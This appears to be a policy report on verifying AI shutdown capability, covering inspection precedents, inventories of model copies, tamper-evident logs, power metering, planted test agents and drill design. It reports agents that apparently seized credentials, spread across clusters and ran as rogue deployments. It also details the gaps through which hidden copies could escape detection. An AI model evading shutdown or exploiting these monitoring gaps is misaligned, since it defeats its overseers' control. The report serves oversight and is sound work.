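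The treaty also requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and forbids them to keep information that turns out to be irrelevant. The inspected state sees a draft report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW decides whether to grant the request, whereas OpenAI made that decision itself in the METR and Redwood investigation.

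The yes-or-no chemical test is the best part to copy for AI. An inspector can check whether a stopped model is still running without reading customers' conversations or seeing how the model was trained. The rule that lets chemical sites log off their computers would have to be dropped, because those computers mostly hold information about what is being inspected, while an AI company's computers run the model under inspection.

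### A power that nobody had used

No state had requested a challenge inspection or the treaty's other special procedure, an investigation of alleged use, in the 28 years up to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Over the previous decade, the OPCW had instead responded to allegations that toxic chemicals had been used or threatened by sending improvised missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain.

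The treaty does not allow the OPCW's staff to start an investigation themselves. The OPCW's director-general reminded member states of this in October 2025, while expressing concern about the growing number of allegations (OPCW 2025).

States probably avoid requesting inspections for several reasons. An accuser has to give its evidence, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone has moved the material, the accused state can claim that the inspectors cleared it. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Gentler methods have often been enough. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that the OPCW had successfully handled a range of failures to implement the treaty, using measures that included informal clarification and technical help.

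The power to demand an inspection may deter a state from cheating even if no one uses it, because the state knows inspectors could come. This is hard to test, and it becomes less plausible each time a serious accusation leads to no request for an inspection. Syria kept undeclared munitions for years under a treaty that allowed any other member to demand an inspection.

An AI law that allows inspection only in an emergency could have the same result. Under the federal AI Kill Switch Act, officials would verify a shutdown only after ordering one, and they might hesitate for years to do so. It would be better to let inspectors start routine checks themselves, so that a visit does not amount to an accusation.

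Keeping an unused power ready is also expensive. The OPCW trains inspectors with live chemical agents and keeps equipment for rapid deployment. Yet in May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not designated points of entry for inspection teams, and 107 had not provided the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Staff may normally serve only seven years, so the organisation loses experience. Since November 2024 it has been able to rehire former inspectors, and it reports that this has helped noticeably.

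Funding is a more immediate problem. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. The shortfall might force it to pause the destruction of weapons in Syria. Any inspectorate that depends on a few large contributors, whether governments or AI companies, is vulnerable in the same way.

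### Registered laboratories and forgotten vials

The US health and agriculture departments run a federal programme that regulates laboratories working with anthrax, Ebola and other listed pathogens. A laboratory must register before holding a listed pathogen, and a registration lasts at most three years. The FBI vets everyone who has access to the pathogens. Federal inspectors visit, sometimes without warning, and the laboratory must also inspect itself every year.

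The laboratory must hold drills or exercises at least once a year to test its plans for security, safety and incidents. It must report a theft, loss or release immediately and follow up with a written form within seven days. On paper, this system is close to what an AI law might require: registration, outside visits, drills and prompt reports.

All of these duties depend on the laboratory knowing what it has. In 2014 Food and Drug Administration staff found vials of smallpox in a refrigerator at the National Institutes of Health. According to National Geographic (2016), the vials had been there since the 1970s, although the virus supposedly survived only at one American centre and in Russia. An inspector could have checked every entry in the register without finding them, because nobody remembered them.

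### Live anthrax from Dugway

The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah produced anthrax spores, treated them with gamma radiation to kill them, and sent them to other laboratories for uses such as testing detection equipment. On 22 May 2015 a commercial laboratory told the Pentagon that it had received live spores, according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015).

The Pentagon first counted 86 laboratories that had received live anthrax, a number that later rose to 194. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports 575 shipments between 2004 and 2015, or about one a week. The US Army's investigation found that the samples came from 17 production lots and went to all 50 states and nine foreign countries. No infections were reported among laboratory workers (Healio, 2015).

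Four military laboratories had irradiated 149 batches since 2003 and reported them safe, according to an account of the Pentagon's review published by US Forces Korea. At Dugway, 17 of the 33 batches still available for testing contained live spores, although the laboratory had certified them as safe.

Inside Defense reports that the review concluded staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly, but that the protocols were flawed in the radiation dose, the test for surviving spores and the prevention of contamination. Dugway irradiated very large batches with too little radiation. According to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, the more important mistake was failing to detect the surviving spores afterwards.

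Dugway tried to grow spores from only 5% of each sample, the smallest share at any of the military laboratories, as The Washington Times (2015) reports. Suppose ten live spores remain, scattered at random. The chance that none of them is in the tested 5% is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the test would miss the contamination about six times in ten. There would have to be about 45 survivors before it caught the contamination 90% of the time. If the staff had tested half of each sample, they would almost never have missed ten.

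They also tested soon after irradiation. Damaged spores may need time to recover before they grow, so a sample could appear dead on the day of the test and still grow later. The Army's investigators considered this possibility but could not confirm it or rule it out.

### Why inspections did not reveal the fault

An inspector who checked the staff's work against the written procedure would have found that they matched. The inspector could not have checked the procedure itself against a national standard for killing anthrax spores, because there was none. The four laboratories reported to different parts of the government and used different protocols. According to The Scientist, the review found that scientists in general did not know enough to design a fully effective procedure.

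The rules at the time also exempted dead pathogens, so once Dugway had declared a batch dead, the laboratory could ship it without the precautions for live anthrax, and the recipient didn't have to be registered. A mistaken test result could therefore exempt live anthrax from the oversight that might have caught the mistake. Regulators later closed this gap by requiring laboratories to validate their method of killing a pathogen and to confirm the result with a test.

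Incident reports could not help either, because Dugway did not know it had released anything, though it had warnings. BuzzFeed reports that Dugway officials told investigators spores survived irradiation 2% to 3% of the time, but investigators found the figure was 21%. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, said someone should have realised from this that something was wrong. According to PBS, the Army faulted a former commander for actions that "perpetuated a complacent atmosphere" and for playing down earlier incidents. But it found too little evidence to blame any single failure, and a stricter commander with the same inadequate test might still have shipped live anthrax.

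Somebody outside the laboratory eventually discovered the problem, as Hugging Face did in 2026. An AI inspectorate should therefore take reports from companies affected by an agent's actions, as well as from developers. It could also search a random sample of old test records for unreported breaches like the ones Anthropic found.

A developer's stop procedure can fail in the same way as Dugway's. Engineers may follow every step, a monitoring tool may show no running copies, and an auditor may confirm both, without anyone having checked whether the tool would detect a surviving copy. Laboratories address this problem with a positive control, a sample known to contain live organisms, which the test has to detect before anyone trusts a negative result. An inspector could arrange for a few harmless copies to survive the stop command and see whether the developer's staff find them.

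## Access and instruments an AI inspector needs

The IAEA missed Iraq's secret work because its routine inspections did not cover the right buildings. An inspector at Dugway would have missed the live spores because the laboratory's test was too weak to detect them. An inspector of AI developers could fail in either way, and therefore needs both access to the right evidence and instruments sensitive enough to detect faults.

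### Five kinds of access

An inspector needs very little access to find out whether a developer has a shutdown plan, but much more to determine whether the plan would work if used now.

Documents are the easiest evidence for a developer to provide. An inspector can use the shutdown plan, duty roster and cloud provider contracts to establish who has authority to stop a model and whether each provider has agreed to help. Comparing them may also reveal mistakes, such as a roster that lists an engineer who has left the company. But documents can't establish that the plan works. For example, Knight Capital's controls failed five months after its chief executive signed the certificate covering them.

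Interviews show whether staff know the plan. An inspector can question a night-shift engineer without a manager present and compare the engineer's answers with the documents. Staff may also mention things nobody passed on, such as the message board an OpenAI team noticed in May. But they may be afraid to criticise their employer, and few people can accurately predict how fast they would act in an emergency.

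Logs of a past incident can show conclusively how long the developer took to respond. The public knows that OpenAI took five and a half hours from the alert to the first stop only because OpenAI published the times. An inspector with the underlying logs could check such figures and examine incidents the developer never made public. However, the logs may be incomplete, as METR and Redwood found with their first set of transcripts, and they describe the developer's systems as they were at the time of the incident.

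An inspector with live read-only data could watch job lists, alerts and stop commands as they appear, so the developer could not select the evidence afterwards. The inspector could establish whether monitoring is running today and how long staff take to answer alerts. Much of this data already exists. OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and it estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Copying the alerts to an inspector should take very little computing by comparison. But months may pass without a severe alert, and the inspector would learn nothing in that time about how staff handle one.

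An inspector with the right to start a drill can choose when it happens and measure how long the developer takes to stop a known set of agents. No other kind of access can show this before a real emergency. But a drill gives no evidence about agents or sites it does not cover, so a developer could pass while an unlisted copy runs elsewhere.

An inspector who can start drills still needs the other kinds of access. Records and interviews can show why a drill failed. When a drill succeeds, the inspector needs the records to check whether the intended mechanism produced the result. Staff at the Salem nuclear plant failed to make this kind of check on 22 February 1983.

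Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from that access, but its warning is plausible. Inspecting a shutdown requires different access from studying a model's behaviour, for which evaluators may need the model's weights or internal calculations. An inspector who times a stop needs job lists, credential records and accurate clocks, and might never send the model a question.

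### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an inspection report need to know how much the inspectors could have missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can use | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model through its API (the interface that customers' programs use), some internal documents, a few interviews | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
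| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of how the company allocates computing, past incidents, interviews across teams | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring, full access to models, authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
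| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks, unannounced visits by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

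An AAL-1 audit could establish almost nothing about shutdown. An auditor with API access can confirm that the model has stopped answering customers, but the developer might have cut off customers while copies of the model kept running for its own researchers.

AAL-2 suits a timed stop of the developer's declared copies, because the auditor can compare the stop command with logs and computing records. The auditor might find, for example, that the developer stopped all 400 declared copies within nine minutes. The auditor would need the continuous monitoring and unrestricted access of AAL-3 to conclude that no other copies were running, and would need AAL-4 if the developer might be hiding copies.

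Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit a single level. For shutdown, a separate level for each finding would be more informative, since an inspector might be very sure of the stop time and much less sure of the list. A level also describes only what auditors can examine and how. A careless team could meet AAL-3 and still overlook a running copy, so somebody should occasionally test the auditors.

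### The list of copies

The basic instrument is a two-part inventory. The first part lists every computing cluster the developer owns or rents and the number of accelerators (the chips that run models) in each. The second lists every copy of every model, where it is, and who is responsible for it.

Inventories tend to leave out less visible models, and Brundage and colleagues call the resulting error "portfolio blindness". A developer has many checkpoints, internal research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for single customers, and it may have transferred weights to a customer-controlled data centre. Auditors can correctly conclude that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere, which may not be a product, as with OpenAI's research model in July.

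An inventory should start from the weight files and record where staff have copied each one and which machines have loaded it. Software can calculate a short fingerprint for any file, so the inspector can recognise an identical file under another name. But even a few minutes of further training changes the fingerprint, so the developer also has to record which model each checkpoint came from. Otherwise, a slightly altered copy will look like a new model.

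### Logs, clocks and credentials

An inspector can make changes to a log detectable, even though it can't prevent a developer, or an agent with stolen administrator rights, from making them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. The developer's system sends the latest fingerprint to the inspector every minute, so if someone recalculates the later fingerprints to hide a change, they won't match the inspector's copies. The fingerprints don't reveal the log's contents.

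This method protects entries only after the system has recorded them, so it doesn't help if an entry was false from the start or if the system never logged an event. A regular "still recording" entry makes gaps visible. The logs should also go to a machine that the agents cannot reach.

The measured stop time also depends on clocks. Suppose an agent takes its first harmful action at 10:00 and the last agent stops at 10:20. If the clock on the machine that logged the action runs four minutes fast, the action is logged at 10:04 and the stop time appears to be 16 minutes instead of 20. The developer could then pass a test it should have failed, even if nobody cheated.

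Inspectors should therefore bring their own clock and use it to establish the earliest and latest times that entries in the developer's log could have been written. At a known moment, the inspector gives the developer a random number to enter in the log. Every later entry in the chain must have been written after that moment, because nobody could have known the number earlier. The fingerprint that the inspector receives a minute later proves that the entries before it already existed.

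Credential records should show every key and account that each agent received, when the agent last used it and when staff revoked it. After a stop, the inspector can pick a sample of revoked credentials and ask staff to try them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. The three depend on each other in practice, since staff can hardly revoke an agent's credentials if they can't tell which agent holds them.

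Network records can show whether a supposedly stopped machine is still communicating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's compliance, describes tamper-evident taps that would record random samples of the data entering and leaving each accelerator or server. Tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, while taps further out are easier to install but reveal less. Outer taps could be enough for an inspector checking a shutdown, because traffic volume alone often shows that a machine is still working, without anyone having to read customers' conversations.

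### Planted agents

The most direct way to check monitoring is to plant something it should detect. With the agreement of one or two senior managers, an inspector could run a harmless agent that tries to open a forbidden file in a test network, and see whether this triggers an alert. The inspector could test the inventory in the same way with an unlisted copy of a small model.

Something close to an independent inspection has already happened at Anthropic. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. One person found these at a company that takes monitoring seriously, which suggests that other developers' monitoring has undiscovered faults too.

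A planted agent should follow a fixed script, hold only dummy credentials and shut itself down after a set time, so the test can't cause an incident. The result applies only to the kind of behaviour in the script. For example, monitoring that detects an agent opening a forbidden file may miss agents that pass each other messages.

### What a power meter can and cannot show

The hardest problem is making sure nothing has been missed, because most of these instruments check what somebody has already listed. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

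Electricity seems to offer a way round this, since a running copy uses power whether or not anyone has listed it. Take an invented site that draws 100 MW, with a meter accurate to within 0.5% of full load. The uncertainty is

100 MW × 0.005 = 0.5 MW = 500 kW

A power reading can't prove that every copy of a model has stopped. At 1 kW each, 500 accelerators could be running without making the reading clearly wrong. If a copy needs eight accelerators, that is enough for 62 copies, each of which can serve many agents at once.

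In practice, the uncertainty would be larger. Cooling uses more power on a hot afternoon, and when a developer stops one model, it may reassign the freed accelerators to other work within minutes. A machine with a copy loaded but no request to process draws little more power than an idle one.

Researchers are trying to get more out of such readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats the power behind a site's meter as a sum,

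P_site(t) = P₀ + P_AI(t)

where P₀ is the constant load and P_AI(t) is what the AI work adds at each moment. A meter that takes 20 readings a second may pick up patterns that training produces. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) asks instead how much computing took place, and derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a power record leaves room for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) moves the measurement to the current supplied to the chips themselves.

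An upper limit would let an inspector report the maximum number of accelerators that could have been running unseen. But this research mainly addresses detecting undeclared work, such as a secret training run. After a shutdown, the inspector has to tell a surviving copy of one model from a permitted copy of another, and both may do the same kind of work and draw the same power.

### Why accounting for 99% of the computing is not enough

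Arms control researchers have proposed a bookkeeping method for data centres that resembles the IAEA's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and a verifier checks it, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The data centre then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

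This argument is much weaker for a shutdown. If the verifier can account for 99% of a day's accelerator-hours at a site with 80,000 accelerators, the remaining 1% is equivalent to 800 accelerators running all day. That is far too little to train a frontier model quickly, but enough to run 100 copies of an existing model.

Random checks have a similar limit. If an inspector compares 300 machines out of 10,000 with the inventory and finds no mistake, the inspector can be 95% confident that the inventory is wrong for fewer than about 1% of machines, but that could still be almost 100 machines. To have a 95% chance of finding a single unlisted machine, the inspector would have to check 9,500. Sampling quickly reveals an inventory with many mistakes, but it probably would not have found the one checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

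Two independent lists can at least show roughly how much is missing. If the developer lists 400 copies, and the inspector finds 100 from network records alone, of which 95 are on the developer's list, the estimated total is

400 × 100 ÷ 95 ≈ 421

so about 21 copies are missing from the list. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if the same copies tend to escape both lists, as they would if someone were hiding them.

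### Combining the records

Inspectors can narrow the gap by combining records that fail in different ways. Suppose the 100 MW site has 80,000 accelerators, and the developer stops one model there while others keep running. The developer reports that 50,000 accelerators are now doing other approved work and 30,000 are idle. The inspector checks the idle ones.

| Record | Supposedly idle accelerators still in question | What could still escape |
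|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | Up to 500 | Copies that together draw less than 0.5 MW |
| Power meters on each rack | 240 that are clearly working | Copies that are loaded but waiting |
| Job records | 80, after 160 prove to be running hardware tests | Copies that run under a false job name |
| Record of which machines loaded the weights | 80, of which 24 loaded the stopped model | Copies made from an unrecorded weight file |

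Rack meters help because the same percentage error amounts to less power on a smaller load. On a rack that draws 100 kW, 0.5% is half a kilowatt, less than one accelerator uses. The last record identifies 24 accelerators, enough to run three surviving copies. Staff stop those 24 accelerators and restart the other 56. Nobody has explained what the 56 were doing, but restarting them clears their memory.

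Inspectors need a different check for copies that are loaded but idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that verifiers might be able to confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds particular data, such as random numbers, which would leave little room for a model. If random numbers filled 95 of the 100 gigabytes on each accelerator, a one-terabyte model would have to be spread across the spare memory of 200 accelerators, where it would run very slowly if it ran at all. This check is still a proposal, and it would interrupt any machine doing useful work.

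The records also do not rule out that a copy of the stopped model is running on the 50,000 working accelerators under the name of an approved job. The inspector could ask which weight file each job in a sample had loaded, but the limits of sampling would apply again.

### Partner clouds

Instruments at the developer's own site cannot detect a copy of the model in another company's data centre. Casper and Mindermann point out that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, the companies that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of them alone can ensure that agents are safe. An inspector whose authority covers only the developer will have to trust a list of copies that the developer itself cannot fully check.

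Invoices are a good cross-check, because the cloud provider writes them for its own reasons. Suppose a developer lists 40 copies at one provider, each on eight accelerators. Over a 30-day month they should use

40 × 8 × 720 hours = 230,400 accelerator-hours

If the invoice shows 236,160 hours, the extra 5,760 are exactly what one more copy would use in a month. Someone then has to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause, such as a failed job that someone ran twice.

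Invoices will not help the inspector where the provider runs the model itself and pays the developer a share of sales. The developer's contract with the provider would then need to give the inspector access to the provider's job records and let the inspector include the provider in a drill. Where a customer holds the weights in its own data centre, the customer's contract needs the same terms.

Even with all these records, an inspector should report the smallest number of copies that the inspection would probably have detected, rather than certify that no copy is running. Chemical laboratories similarly report a substance as "below the detection limit" rather than absent.

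### Leaks, trade secrets and stolen accounts

Developers have good reasons to be wary of inspectors. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and every additional person with access could leak more. An inspector who works for several developers might also carry one company's ideas to another, even without meaning to. Export rules may bar some foreign inspectors from seeing certain information.

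When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" reads the confidential papers in a controlled room, and its members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI inspectors could likewise work on site, on computers that the developer issues and monitors, under agreements with penalties for leaks. The lead inspector could divide the work so that nobody sees everything. METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026.

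Monitoring the inspectors' computers could show the developer what they plan to test. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that protect the developer's secrets and also hide the tests from the developer. OpenMined has tried its PySyft software for this purpose with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that no customer used.

Managed access would keep most secrets out of a shutdown inspection, except for the inventory, which is a complete list of where a company keeps its model weights. That list would help a thief, so inspectors should not take a copy away. They could read it in a secure room and leave with only its fingerprint (a cryptographic hash). On the next visit, they could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed the old list.

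Inspectors' accounts could also become a target for criminals, or for agents like those that obtained the credentials of OpenAI's monitoring tool in July. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to give agents access only to what they need for their task, according to Gulf News, and the same rule should apply to inspectors. Their accounts should be read-only, work only from particular machines and expire at the end of each visit. To start a drill, an inspector should give the order to a named member of staff, who then runs the test, so that nobody can shut down a service by stealing the inspector's password.

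A developer may still refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion from any unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would do best to refuse.

Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, worries that inspectors inside a company will be too friendly to it. In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), he compares embedded evaluators to cult members reporting on their own cult, and says regulators should make companies disclose their models' architecture, training data and tests. His comparison is more persuasive for interviews, where inspectors depend on what colleagues tell them, than for timed drills, where friendly and hostile inspectors would record the same time. Disclosing a model's architecture also would not show how long its developer takes to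 stop it.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers said more about shutdown in 2026 than before, but outsiders could check very little of what they said. The Indian Express reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September that most AI companies have ways to shut down their systems. He also thought lawmakers might need to require them.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the most comparable answers from companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It asked them which of five emergency measures they had, including a tested ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours and a full live drill in the past year. The Chinese developer Z.ai claimed all five. OpenAI described its ability to withdraw or restrict models, its response plans and its on-call staff, but did not mention a full drill. Anthropic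 referred to its published policies. The index shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

Nobody verified these answers, and the most complete one came from a company whose overall grade was D-. OpenAI's answer was probably true but limited. It cited its 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, but replacing one version of a public product with another is much easier than finding every copy of a research model. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about six weeks before OpenAI had to do the harder task.

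The Future of Life Institute also asked companies what access outside testers had before a model's release. OpenAI and Meta gave at least one tester a version without the usual safety training, and Google DeepMind switched off some filters. None of the three reported giving testers direct access to a model's weights or internal calculations. Two companies said the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, about the length of a short AAL-1 audit. All this access was for studying how models behave.

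For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than evaluators had received before. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access included the companies' most capable internal models and details of how staff used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", though not ones that would be hard to remove. In a rogue deployment, agents run without any human knowing, so the developer's inventory would not include it.

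OpenAI claimed on 9 November that a central system, described in *Control Room*, can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an ID from Control Room and sends it with every request for output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. The delay arises because the engine stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking again for every request. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests.

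This is a clear improvement on July. In the earlier hypothetical case of 1,200 agents, shortening the stop from four minutes to 35 seconds would cut the number of actions the agents take during it from 48,000 to 7,000. But the 35 seconds exclude the time a person or automated system takes to detect a problem and decide to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's other software may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of stops or false alarms. The system covers only research. OpenAI has separate tools for withdrawing the models that serve customers.

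Control Room also makes completeness easier to check. If every engine requires a valid ID, an unlisted job gets no output, so the inspector needs a full list of engines instead of a full list of jobs. Raj reports that the engines use a small number of uniform code paths, whereas research jobs vary and change often. An inspector could send each engine one request with no ID and another with the ID of a stopped job. Any engine that answered either request would fail the test. The inspector could then switch off Control Room in a test cluster and confirm that its engines reject every request.

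These tests would not cover an engine that is missing from OpenAI's list, or a copy of the weights that someone runs with other software. Control Room stops jobs, so staff can stop a whole model only if they know which jobs use it. An inspector could test this by picking an obscure checkpoint, asking the engineers on duty to stop every job that depends on it, and timing how long they take to show that none is left.

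## Designing the drill: scenarios, number of trials and schedule

An inspector with the right to start a drill has to decide which scenario to stage, how many successful trials to require and how soon to return. A drill that involves people, live systems and a partner company takes months to prepare and happens a few times a year. An automatic test of a single control takes almost no effort and can run every night, but it doesn't show whether anyone would use the control.

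### From a meeting room to a full stop

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) settled much of the vocabulary for drills. It distinguishes exercises, which check people and plans, from tests, which check equipment. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads staff through an emergency in discussion only. In a functional exercise, staff do their emergency jobs in a simulated environment. A test takes place in the real working environment if possible, and it may cover one component, a whole system or everything a plan depends on.

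| Type | Example at an AI developer | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Managers discuss an alert at 3 a.m. | They know the plan and agree on who decides | Whether anything in the plan works |
| Functional exercise | On-call staff handle a staged alert in a test network | They notice, decide and act in time | Whether the real stop command works |
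| Component test | Software ends one test agent and tries its old credentials | This control works today | Whether the controls work together |
| Full stop of a live system | Staff stop every copy of a working model | The whole chain worked once | Whether it would work again |

Tabletop exercises are cheap, and a good one can expose a bad decision rule. Zhang and colleagues recommend holding them regularly and basing them on past incidents and near-misses. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 would make a good scenario. The facilitator would give managers only the report of suspicious network scanning, and would mention the agents' message board only if someone asked what other teams had seen. Managers who decided to let the run continue would be repeating the original mistake without causing any harm.

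Grance and colleagues suggest holding a tabletop exercise before a functional one, so that staff don't spend the expensive functional exercise learning the plan. They also prefer short scenarios, because people given a long one tend to argue about its details.

### Google's disaster tests

For years, software companies have broken their own live systems on purpose. Google's reliability engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes it as an annual event of several days in which Google causes real failures and bars leaders and experts from helping.

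In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre near its headquarters and disconnecting the headquarters. Offices elsewhere had to take over the emergency work, but the outage also affected the system for redirecting alerts to them. An internal approvals system moved successfully to another site, but it was useless there because all the critical approvers were at headquarters, and only they could change the list of approvers. A developer has the same weakness if its stop order needs one particular executive's approval.

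Other faults were more basic. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people tried to join, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, a data centre had to buy diesel without its usual approvers. Staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card. Testing only the backup generator would not have revealed these problems.

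To limit the damage from its tests, Google has engineers from different teams review each one beforehand and requires a plan for reversing it. Engineers can first run a new test in an isolated copy of the system, although the copy may differ from the real one. During the event, a command centre monitors all the tests and steps in when one goes wrong.

A Google team can also declare in advance that its service would fail a particular test. Google then records a failure and skips the outage, but no team can declare a pass in advance. An inspector of AI developers could adopt the same rule, so that a developer that admits it cannot stop one of its clusters in time would fail the test for that cluster without having to interrupt anyone's work.

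Even with these precautions, DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue, and it occupies hundreds of employees for several days. Google Cloud says the company still runs the tests regularly, so Google evidently considers them worthwhile.

### Netflix's small, frequent failures

Netflix takes a different approach, which its engineers call chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers on working days. Engineers know that any server may go down, so they design their software to keep running when one does.

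Netflix later built a platform that tests more complicated failures on a small share of its customers. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching fails for 1% of users. It works normally for another 1%, who serve as a comparison. The platform counts how many people in each group manage to start a video, with new figures every second, and ends the experiment if the failure hurts viewers too much. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region.

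An AI developer could similarly stop 1% of its research agents at random and compare their projects with those of the other agents. It could also move 1% of customers to another model and shut down the copies they had been using. If something went wrong, few people would notice.

Netflix's experience also shows how a successful test can mislead. In one experiment, its engineers made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. But Netflix also had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a failure the experiment had not covered. Inspectors should therefore vary how a stop command fails, for example by having it return an error in one drill and report success but do nothing in another.

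*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of work on chaos engineering, reports that several writers have reservations about the risk of experimenting on live systems. It concludes that live experiments are generally preferable if engineers can control the fault they introduce. For AI, the choice should also depend on who uses the model. A hospital may depend on a model for urgent work, so the copies of the model that serve it should stay out of the experiment until the hospital has a tested substitute.

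### A night-time drill at an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkspur has its own data centre and rents machines from a partner cloud. It wants to run 2,000 research agents at once, 1,500 at its own site and 500 at the partner's. An IVO has to find out whether Larkspur can stop them.

The IVO's drill director writes a one-page scenario. All 2,000 agents do realistic work in sealed test networks, using dummy accounts, so the staff on duty see what looks like an ordinary research run. Twelve of the agents follow a fixed script that has them open files on a server they have no permission to use. The IVO also plants a harmless copy of a small model at each of the two sites. Neither copy is listed in Larkspur's inventory.

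Five people outside the IVO and the regulator know about the drill. One is Larkspur's head of research, who normally decides whether to stop a run and has agreed not to answer her phone. Telling her does not weaken the test, because her role is to be absent. The others are the head of infrastructure, two engineers who are not on duty, and a manager at the partner cloud. If anyone at Larkspur tries to call the regulator, a member of the IVO's team takes the call and plays the regulator.

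The drill starts at 02:40 on a Sunday, because a drill during working hours would hide weaknesses in the response when most staff are away. Netflix sensibly runs its software experiments only between nine and five on weekdays, so that engineers are at work if one goes wrong. Larkspur instead has its head of infrastructure and the two off-duty engineers awake and on site as a rescue crew, but they are not allowed to help the staff on duty.

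Nobody announces the start. The clock begins when the first scripted agent opens a forbidden file, and the director will end the drill early if any of these things happens:

- A customer's service slows down or fails.
- Any traffic leaves the test networks.
- A scripted agent departs from its script.
- A real emergency begins.
- Ninety minutes pass.

Grance and colleagues recommend that every member of the test team be able to end a test immediately, and the IVO follows this advice. The rescue crew and the partner's manager end the drill by cutting the power to the test machines. They do not rely on Larkspur's stop command, because the drill may show that it doesn't work.

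The IVO and Larkspur agreed on the pass mark beforehand. Within 60 minutes of the first forbidden action, staff must stop every agent, find both planted copies and confirm that nothing is left. A sample of 50 revoked credentials must also fail when staff try them. The 60-minute limit is a judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took up to 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters, so an hour would have left a wide margin. An hour might be too long for a faster model.

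| Time | Event | Minutes since first action |
|---|---|---|
| 02:40 | A scripted agent opens a forbidden file | 0 |
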